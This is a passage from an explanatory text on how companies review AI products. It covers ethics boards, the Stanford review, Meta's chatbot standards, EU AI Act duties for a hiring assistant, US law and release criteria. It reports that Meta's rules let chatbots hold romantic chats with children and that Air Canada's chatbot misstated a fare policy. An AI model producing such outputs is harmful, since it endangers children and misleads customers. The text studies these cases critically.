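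Outside boards attract the most publicity, and two of them failed publicly. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight members, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The dispute was about who should be on the council, and hardly anyone had time to ask what it could have reviewed in four meetings a year.

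Axon's board lasted longer. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

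The same board changed one product by giving advice but could delay another only through resignations that broke up the board. Resignation is a strong protest, but members can use it only once. A company that wants a board's advice to count in hard cases could promise not to announce a product while the board objects, or at least to publish the objection with the announcement.

Applicants know things that none of these reviewers do, such as what it is like to send 50 applications and get no reply. They can help fill in the table of harms, and they should see the safeguards while the provider can still change them. But a dozen applicants can't speak for 60,000, and a company can easily find a dozen who approve. It's better if a trade union or a disability organisation chooses some of them, and if the company tells everyone afterwards which of their suggestions it rejected and why.

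A sensible approach for the hiring assistant would combine an ethicist embedded from the first sketch, consultation before the design is final, and a central office that can refuse approval. An outside board is too slow to review single products, but it could decide broader questions, such as whether the provider should sell software that ranks people at all.

### What review changes

The best-described scheme is the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues set up at Stanford University to fill a gap in the oversight of AI research. American universities have review boards that protect the human subjects of research, but under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Many also decline to review AI projects that don't study people directly. Checklists and drop-in sessions are voluntary, so they reach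 the researchers who already care about ethics.

The Stanford review has leverage because a large AI funding programme withholds grants until the review is complete. Applicants attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world. The programme judges the proposals on merit, then sends those it would like to fund to a panel of academics from fields including anthropology, medicine and computer science. The panel reads the statements and may raise a risk that the researchers missed or suggest a collaborator. It can recommend against a grant, but the programme insisted on keeping the final decision.

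In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, dual use (harmful uses of the same technology) and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Some of that influence may have come from writing the statement, before the panel gave any feedback.

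These results are encouraging for a process that takes researchers little time. But they come from people's accounts of their own projects, with no comparison group, and the scheme's designers wrote the study, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Nobody checked whether the finished research did less harm. Academic projects also don't have a customer waiting for Monday's release. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies look for similar leverage in their own budgets, such as permission to hire. The hiring assistant's provider could delay approval for a team's second engineer until the impact assessment is finished.

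AI conferences also review ethics, but after the research is complete. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS attached ethical conditions to its acceptance of several papers and rejected one paper on ethical grounds. In 2023, the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Earlier studies of these reviews looked at single rounds and didn't examine whether the reviews shaped the research.

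Evidence from companies is mostly less favourable. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Teams looked for unbalanced data and tried to correct it, but inconsistently, and they often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. Without a formal review, then, product managers weigh ethical questions against all their other work, and often put the other work first.

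Team members can catch some problems without a formal reviewer. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on 25 interviews in four AI teams at a software company with offices in Brazil and Portugal. Participants described how colleagues with different backgrounds questioned assumptions and noticed bias in data and models. This is some evidence in favour of ethical work inside the team, but the researchers chose the teams partly by availability and relied on participants' accounts rather than measuring whether the products were less biased.

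Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed people in their workplace (contextual inquiry), and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers have therefore learned a lot about what practitioners think of ethics work but much less about whether it changes products.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and covered Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quoted a rule that allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another rule allowed them to describe a child's attractiveness and included a sample acceptable answer addressed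 to an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

The reporter Jeff Horwitz explained in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that staff and contractors used Meta's chatbot rules to decide which outputs to accept when they trained the models. The rules were thus a behaviour specification, and they paired acceptable answers with unacceptable ones, as OpenAI recommends.

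Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules on chatbots and minors inconsistently. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. It did not revise some other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the new version.

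The US senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. In his letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in force, and demanded every version of the standards by 19 September. By the end of August, Meta had announced that it would train its bots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would limit teenagers to characters for education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that a second spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, called these changes interim and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Her explanation would mean that the policy itself was wrong, whereas Stone's, that the examples contradicted Meta's policies, would mean that its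 reviewers had approved a mistake.

In January 2026, a New Mexico court released some internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the main ones. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

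The messages suggest that the safety staff got part of what they wanted. One employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also opposed adults' use of underage romantic characters and wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a February meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, and that the managers of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The filing contained nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. A week before the messages became public, Meta announced that it was removing teenagers' access to AI companions until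 it had built a new version.

A jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, and a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The reported verdict concerned Meta's apps generally, so it doesn't establish who was responsible for the chatbot standards.

A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation at Meta testified that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about the harm to teenagers from image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery (Law360, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists a ban on certain "cosmetic procedure" filters among the terms. The settlement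 also provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

### What the documents leave open

The documents show that the standards permitted these conversations and listed their approvers, and that safety staff had objected to related features in early 2024. They don't show why the reviewers approved the standards. Nobody outside Meta knows how closely the chief ethicist read the 200 pages, or whether he or she first objected and was overruled.

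The approvers may have overlooked the passages. The rule came with an explanation and a limit at age 13, so whoever wrote it had evidently thought about it, but a busy approver could still have skipped the page.

The approvers may also have answered a narrower question than the public assumed. The document states that acceptable outputs are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Horwitz describes its purpose as deciding when an answer is bad enough to justify changing the model. A reviewer applying that standard might tolerate a sentence she would never have approved as a feature. This would be a serious error where children are concerned, but a company could prevent it by stating above each signature what the reviewer is approving.

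Most people attributed the approval to commercial pressure. Common Dreams quotes Reuters' report that current and former employees said the document reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing use of its chatbots. Two people also told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. The messages about parental controls are consistent with this explanation, but it covers only what the leadership wanted, not what the ethicist or the lawyers were thinking when they approved the text. The approvers may also have shared a blind spot. Earlier versions of the standards, with each reviewer's comments, would help establish why they approved it.

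### Whether company ethics review is mainly for show

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for review that improves a company's reputation without changing its products. They argue that because the company chooses the reviewers, pays them and can ignore them, those who object too often will leave or lose influence, and the rest will learn to raise only the objections they can win. Bernstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that internal compliance structures don't necessarily make an organisation behave more ethically and may end up existing only for show. Such review could even do harm, because an engineer who doubts a rule may drop her doubts when she sees that the chief ethicist has approved it.

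Defenders reply that the critics see only the failures. When an adviser talks a team out of a bad idea in its first week, there is no product, no scandal and often no record. Advice is also easiest to follow at that stage. Bernstein and colleagues make the same case for early review, before researchers have committed to particular data, models and ways of measuring success. In one public example, Axon followed its advisers' advice on face recognition.

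Sincere reviewers can still fail to change anything important if they win only when the company has nothing to lose, so the arguments both sides sometimes make about reviewers' sincerity are beside the point. The former Meta executive who testified about the filters also said that the company's employees generally meant well, and Sinha and Davis appear to have meant what they wrote.

The public evidence favors the critics where an objection would cost a company money or slow its growth, as with Axon's drones and Meta's parental controls. The evidence for early influence comes mostly from participants' accounts of their own roles, and companies hold the records that could strengthen it.

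The number of refusals is a weak measure of how much influence ethics reviewers have. If a company refuses two products out of 450, its review may be lax, or its teams may have learned not to propose products that reviewers would refuse. It is more informative to separate objections by how much they would disrupt the company's plans. For example, reviewers might raise 40 objections in a year, and the company might accept 30 of the 32 that call for a notice or a change of wording but only one of the eight that would delay a launch. The company could truthfully announce that it follows its ethics reviewers 78% of the time, but a critic would be right to say that the review is mostly for show.

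A company could use dated drafts to test the claim about early influence. It could give outside experts two versions of each design, from before and after the first ethics meeting, without telling them which is which. If the experts can't tell which version treats affected people better, the meetings probably have little effect. Designs also improve for other reasons, so a stronger test would assign ethicists at random. For example, 30 of 60 new low-risk products could get an ethicist from the first week, and the other 30 only at the usual review before release. The company could then compare the designs, complaints and delays.

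Personnel records would also be informative, because if reviewers who blocked a profitable product tend to be gone within two years, their successors will have noticed and may hesitate to block one themselves.

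## Checking legal compliance

Executives are more likely to listen to a lawyer who finds a breach of the law than to an ethics reviewer who objects to a product, because a regulator or court can enforce the law, while the reviewer may have only her arguments. But the lawyer has to find the breach while the company can still act on it, and she may have to prove years later what the company did.

Lawyers and compliance staff first list the laws that apply, which depend on what the company does and where it sells. They classify the product under each law, turn the legal duties into product requirements, and collect evidence that the product meets them. Somebody then approves the release or records the remaining legal risk, and the compliance staff watch for changes in the law until the company retires the product.

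### The company's role and the laws that apply

For the hiring assistant, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Neither can avoid the EU's AI Act just by moving out of the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and companies outside the EU if people use the product's output in the EU. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* gives the example of an American or British company that assesses candidates based in the EU.

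After the sale, the retailer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the assistant or substantially modifies it, for instance by making an unplanned change to the purpose the original provider assessed. If the retailer's IT department adapts the assistant to choose staff for redundancy, the retailer may take on all the provider's duties without anyone in IT realising.

The original provider then has to help. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, that help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. The software company needs similar help from the supplier of the model inside the assistant, and the Act requires them to specify that help in a written agreement. A lawyer should negotiate the agreement before the purchase, while the supplier still has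 a reason to accept it.

The list includes other laws besides the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies because the assistant processes personal data. Irish and Polish equality and employment law apply because the assistant affects who gets a job. Copyright law may also restrict the material that engineers train it on. It helps to note the fact that triggers each law, so that an engineer can warn the lawyer when that fact changes.

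The GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The retailer would like the assistant to reject the 180 applicants who seem to lack the essential criteria, but this would probably break the rule unless one of the narrow exceptions applied. Adding a recruiter may not be enough to comply. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR where a lender relied heavily on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to the assistant's rankings if a recruiter accepts nearly all of them.

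### Why ranking applicants counts as high risk

The AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection in point 4(a).

The European Commission's *Employment* includes an example almost exactly like the hiring assistant. The software in the example compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and ranks candidates for recruiters. Recruiters can override the ranking, but the Commission still classifies the software as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input into their decision.

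Some hiring software falls under exceptions for minor tasks. The Commission's examples include software that confirms a credential with an official register, schedules interviews, or organises CVs in a searchable database, none of which involves judging an applicant. The part of the assistant that extracts text from CVs might qualify if it were a separate product, but the provider sells it together with the ranking. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show the authorities its reasons if they ask.

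McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone, such as a recruiter's final say, does not change a hiring tool's high-risk classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a tool can be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even where a recruiter remains formally responsible.

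A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines partly by what the provider writes in its sales material. A lawyer therefore has to read that material as well as the engineers' description of the system.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules for recruitment were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would depend on were not ready. The amended text gives these dates:

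| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate material of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Generators on the market before August 2026 must also mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
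| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary because a company that relied on it could have missed the new bans. Violating a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that the earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply.

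A provider breaks the new bans if it builds a product for abuse, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces abusive material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore needs a tester to try to produce such material and an engineer to respond when users report a way around the filters. The test records then become legal evidence. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such material.

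The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when that type and model was first sold. If the software company sells the hiring assistant to one retailer in November 2027, it could sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives providers a reason to launch early and not to improve the product afterwards. Retraining the assistant to close the gap between Polish and English applications might count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't define exactly what counts. The compliance officer therefore needs a dated record of what was on sale and of every later change.

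### What the Act requires, and who does it

The Act mostly names companies rather than job titles, so each company has to decide who will do the work. For the hiring assistant, a sensible division would be:

| Duty | Work on the hiring assistant | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify harms to applicants and revise the list as long as the product is in use | Product manager as risk owner, with an ethics reviewer to challenge him |
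| Data | Check that training and test applications suit the product's purpose, and look for bias | Data manager and tester |
| Technical documentation | Explain how the product works and meets the requirements, before the first sale | Engineer as author, compliance officer as checker |
| Human oversight | Build the means to understand, override and stop the assistant, and then use them | Designer at the provider, trained recruiter at the retailer |
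| Quality management | Write and maintain the procedures for testing, changes, records and complaints | Quality manager, under a named executive |
| Deployer's duties | Follow the instructions, supply suitable data, tell people about the assistant, monitor it | HR manager at the retailer |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Describe who could suffer harm and how to respond | Assessor at the deployer, if the duty applies |
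| Incident reporting | Investigate and notify the authority in time | Incident manager with a lawyer on call |

Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. The provider of the hiring assistant checks its own product and declares that it conforms. Until an authority investigates, the provider's compliance staff may be the only people who have compared the declaration with the product.

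**Risk management and testing.** Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from a German regulator, describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, testing has to use measures and thresholds that the provider set in advance. The requirement that 95 of 100 translated pairs land within five places of each other would fit this rule if somebody wrote it down before seeing the results. The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap, so a lawyer still has to judge whether five places could amount to discrimination.

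To test whether the assistant disadvantages people who have been ill, testers may need health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The translated pairs are enough to test the language gap, so a tester who also asked for applicants' ethnic origin would probably fail the necessity test. Article 4a also covers deployers, so the retailer could run its own check, although the article doesn't require it to.

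**Documentation and quality management.** The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements of a provider's quality management system, including a strategy for complying with the law, a procedure for handling changes to the product, a schedule of tests and a statement of who is responsible for what. The system must be proportionate to the company's size. Small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and limits on turnover or assets.

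**Oversight and the deployer.** The provider has to give recruiters the means to interpret the ranking correctly and notice when the assistant behaves oddly. It can build these into the software or specify measures for the retailer to carry out. DLA Piper advises deployers to record overrides and look for patterns in them. (Whether overseers really catch errors is a separate question from whether the company appointed them.)

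The retailer also has duties that no provider can perform for it. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires it to ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the assistant's purpose. An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work, and it must tell applicants that they are subject to one. If the HR manager has reason to think that the assistant presents a serious risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, she must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use, so she needs another way to fill vacancies.

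The retailer doesn't have to do a **fundamental-rights assessment**. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A public hospital that bought the same assistant would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what the risks to them are, how the system will be overseen, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to notify the authority of the results. The hospital can refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap. The retailer may well need a data protection assessment too, and adding the hospital's questions to it would take perhaps a few days.

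A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify even if nobody is injured. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

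Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the incident's causes. An engineer who learned that the assistant was misranking Polish applicants would want to fix it right away. The incident manager has to stop her from overwriting the evidence, while the retailer stops using the rankings.

Incident reporting starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the amendment didn't change that date. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply to recruitment until December 2027, so the hiring assistant's provider probably has nothing to report under this article before then.

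### From legal duties to evidence

"Inform the natural persons" is too vague for an engineer to build from, so a lawyer and a product manager have to turn it into a specific requirement. For example, they could require a notice about the assistant to appear, in the language of the application, before anyone can submit it. A tester could then apply 20 times by every route, including the paper form in the shop, and check that the notice appears each time. The paper form is the most likely to fail, because it belongs to a different department.

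For each requirement, the compliance officer records the test result, the date, the product version and the tester's name. If the provider releases version 12 with a test report for version 9, she has no evidence about version 12 unless somebody explains why the changes couldn't have affected the result.

The lawyer can then conclude that the company complies, that it doesn't, or that the law is unclear. If the company doesn't comply, it should not release the product, and an executive should not accept a known breach as a business risk. If the law is unclear, the lawyer writes a memo setting out the question, the arguments on each side and what would happen if the company turned out to be wrong, and a named executive decides. For example, the memo might address how strongly recruiters may rely on a ranking before it becomes an automated decision. It should carry a review date, since a court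 may settle the matter.

Summaries help compliance staff notice changes in the law, but staff should check the legal text before they act. According to Orrick's summary of the 2026 amendment, older systems come under the high-risk rules if companies "substantially modified" them. The wording in the amended article is "significant changes in their designs", and the Act defines substantial modification separately. Orrick also gives August 2028 as the deadline for a Commission act on overlaps with product law, but the date in the Official Journal of the European Union is August 2027. A lawyer who relied on the summary could apply the wrong test to an update and plan for the wrong year.

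Official guidance may also arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring products after sale, so a provider that waits for it could have only three months to prepare before the duties begin for AI used in recruitment.

### American law

The United States has no general federal statute like the AI Act. American lawyers mostly work from older laws on discrimination, consumer protection and privacy, together with newer state and city rules. They focus more on who could sue, and for what, than on classifying products by level of risk.

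Suppose the retailer opens shops in Chicago, and the assistant shortlists 40% of applicants born in the United States but 20% of those born in Poland. Federal law forbids employment discrimination by national origin, and it can apply to a neutral criterion that has unequal effects.

20% ÷ 40% = 0.5

Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer would then have to show that its criteria relate to the job and that the business needs them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still bring their own.

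Rejected job applicants can also sue the company that sells the hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a case could proceed on the theory that the seller acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but a provider should no longer assume that only its customers can be sued.

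Some US states and cities add their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to give notice when they use it for decisions such as hiring. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools each year, which is stricter than the EU's approach of letting the provider check itself. However, the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the assistant could pass even if it ranked people lower for writing in Polish.

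Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Testing the chatbot as part of quality assurance could have prevented the complaint.

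The FTC used the same power in 2026 to investigate the largest AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed its demands to the two companies in mid-October and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The demands don't establish that either company broke the law.

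The investigation gives compliance staff a reason to check the company's public statements as carefully as its products. A claim such as "our assistant is free of bias" needs a test report to support it. If the testers have measured a gap of four places, their report could become evidence of deception. The same applies if a company tells customers that it keeps its voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026.

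### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

When customers ask about compliance, companies often respond with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To earn a certificate, a company needs policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. An outside auditor examines the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate shows that the auditor found that the company's management system met the standard within a stated scope.

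The audit is useful evidence that the company has procedures and that somebody looks at them, but the auditor doesn't test whether the hiring assistant ranks people fairly. Suppose the provider's procedure requires a language test before each release, and the auditor finds a signed test report for every release she samples. The provider deserves its certificate even if every report records the same four-place gap and an executive accepted it each time.

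Sampling can miss failures too. If the provider skipped the test for four of 40 releases and the auditor picks five releases at random, the chance that she picks none of those four is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

so she would miss the problem more often than not. A customer should ask which products and offices the certificate covers, and then ask for the test results for the version it is buying.

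An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft, issued on 30 October 2025, turns that article into controls that companies can implement and auditors can check. In ELOT's *prEN 18286*, quality can mean compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations more freedom to set their own objectives. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 by itself, a European standard also gives companies a legal presumption of compliance once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, but someone still has to test the product.

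### Pirated books and a false promise

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each.

The judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought. But he refused to treat it as fair use that Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection. The authors did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot had given users infringing copies of their books, so, as with ROSS's search tool, testing the outputs would not have exposed the problem.

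Anyone who asked where each file came from would have found the problem in an afternoon. A company can require engineers to register a dataset before downloading it, recording its source, its licence and the name of the lawyer who approved it, but this works only if the lawyer can stop the download. Alsup's order quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", which suggests that the company knew there was a lawful but slower way to get the books. More legal information might therefore not have helped much, but a lawyer's refusal might have saved the company $1.5 billion, even if it delayed the work by months.

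The Air Canada case involved a tiny sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not grant reductions after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page of the website that set out this policy.

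In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for what the chatbot on its website told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect a customer to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and other countries' rules on misleading statements differ. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on a court treating its chatbot as a separate party.

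A tester with a list of fare rules could have caught this error, as could have happened with New York City's chatbot for businesses. The lawyer could have told her which errors matter most. Answers about prices, refunds and deadlines can commit the company or mislead people into spending money, so they should get more test cases than answers about the onboard menu. The lawyer could also have insisted that the chatbot show the official wording for these questions or pass them to an employee. The hiring assistant's provider would face the same problem if it added a chatbot that told applicants they had until Friday when the vacancy closed on Wednesday.

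### How compliance fails

Lawyers often see a product too late. If the lawyer reviewing the hiring assistant first hears about it a week before release, she can add a notice or rewrite the contract, but she can't easily undo the training. Perhaps the engineers trained it on 60,000 old applications from people who had agreed only to be considered for a job. Removing those applications would mean training it again and repeating the tests, which would take months. In the first week, she could have asked for different data in a single email. After a lawyer delays a launch, product managers may be tempted to call her even later next time, so it's better if registering a project alerts her automatically.

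Documents can also be out of date, or wrong from the start. The technical file may state that a recruiter reads every application, while the logs show that each one was open for two seconds. The supplier may have replaced the model since the engineer wrote the file. A reviewer who only looks for missing pages will approve the file in both cases. It would be better for the compliance officer to pick five statements from the file every month and ask an engineer to demonstrate them on the version that customers use. She might also ask a recruiter about them, who has less reason to defend the file.

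Some of these mismatches begin with the lawyers. If a compliance team copies its risk assessment from another product, the document will look thorough, with the right headings and perhaps 40 risks, but it won't include the misread diploma. Engineers soon notice that nobody uses the document and stop correcting it.

Finally, people take "lawful" to mean "acceptable". The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons, but it defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that judged an applicant's eagerness from her voice in a recorded interview would probably break the ban, but judging it from her letter would not. She may lose the job either way, for example because she writes stiffly in her second language. The lawyer can correctly report that the ban doesn't cover letters, and an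 ethics reviewer can still object to ranking people by them.

The same gap appears wherever the law grants an exemption. The retailer needn't assess fundamental rights because it isn't a public body, and an assistant released in November 2027 and not changed since needn't meet the high-risk requirements. These exemptions limit what an authority can demand, but they don't reduce the risks to applicants. A lawyer can make the difference clear by writing "I have found no law against this" instead of "approved", and by naming the reviewer who still has to decide whether the company should do it.

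## Deciding on release and correcting the product afterwards

A few days before a release, the hiring assistant's provider may have a lawyer who has found no law against the product, an ethics reviewer who objects to it, testers who report a small gap between languages, and a product manager who has already promised a release date. Someone has to decide whether to release the product, and someone has to check later whether that decision was right, because even careful reviewers will miss some faults.

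### From findings to one decision

The provider can settle part of the decision before it has any results by setting blocking criteria, which are conditions the product must meet before release. For example, at least 95 of 100 translated pairs must land within five places of each other. Each layer proposes its own criteria, and the provider fixes them in advance, as with the conditions for refusal in the impact assessment.

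A criterion can be a number or a comparison, for example that no group of applicants does worse than under the version now on sale. It can also depend on judgement, for example that two experienced recruiters have each used the assistant for a day and neither wants to hold it back. A judgement-based criterion is easier to dispute, but it can cover faults that nobody has learned to measure.

The named executive who can overrule reviewers decides any question the criteria don't settle. She should read the reviewers' own reports rather than the product manager's summary. The record should quote any objection she overrules, so that an auditor can later count how often the objectors were right.

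The decision can also be to release the product with conditions, such as limiting it to fewer customers or switching off a feature. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after rating it a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level under the company's rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safeguards. When the safeguards flag an action, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a task sent through the programming interface stops.

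An exception is permission to release a product that misses a criterion. It needs an expiry date, because an open-ended exception lowers the criterion without the company acknowledging it. If a provider grants one exception with each monthly release and never closes any, its product will have 12 known faults after a year, each of which looked tolerable when considered alone. On the expiry date, the affected feature should switch off unless somebody makes a new decision, because nobody has a reason to look at the exception again if the feature stays on by default.

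### A veto, a vote or one executive

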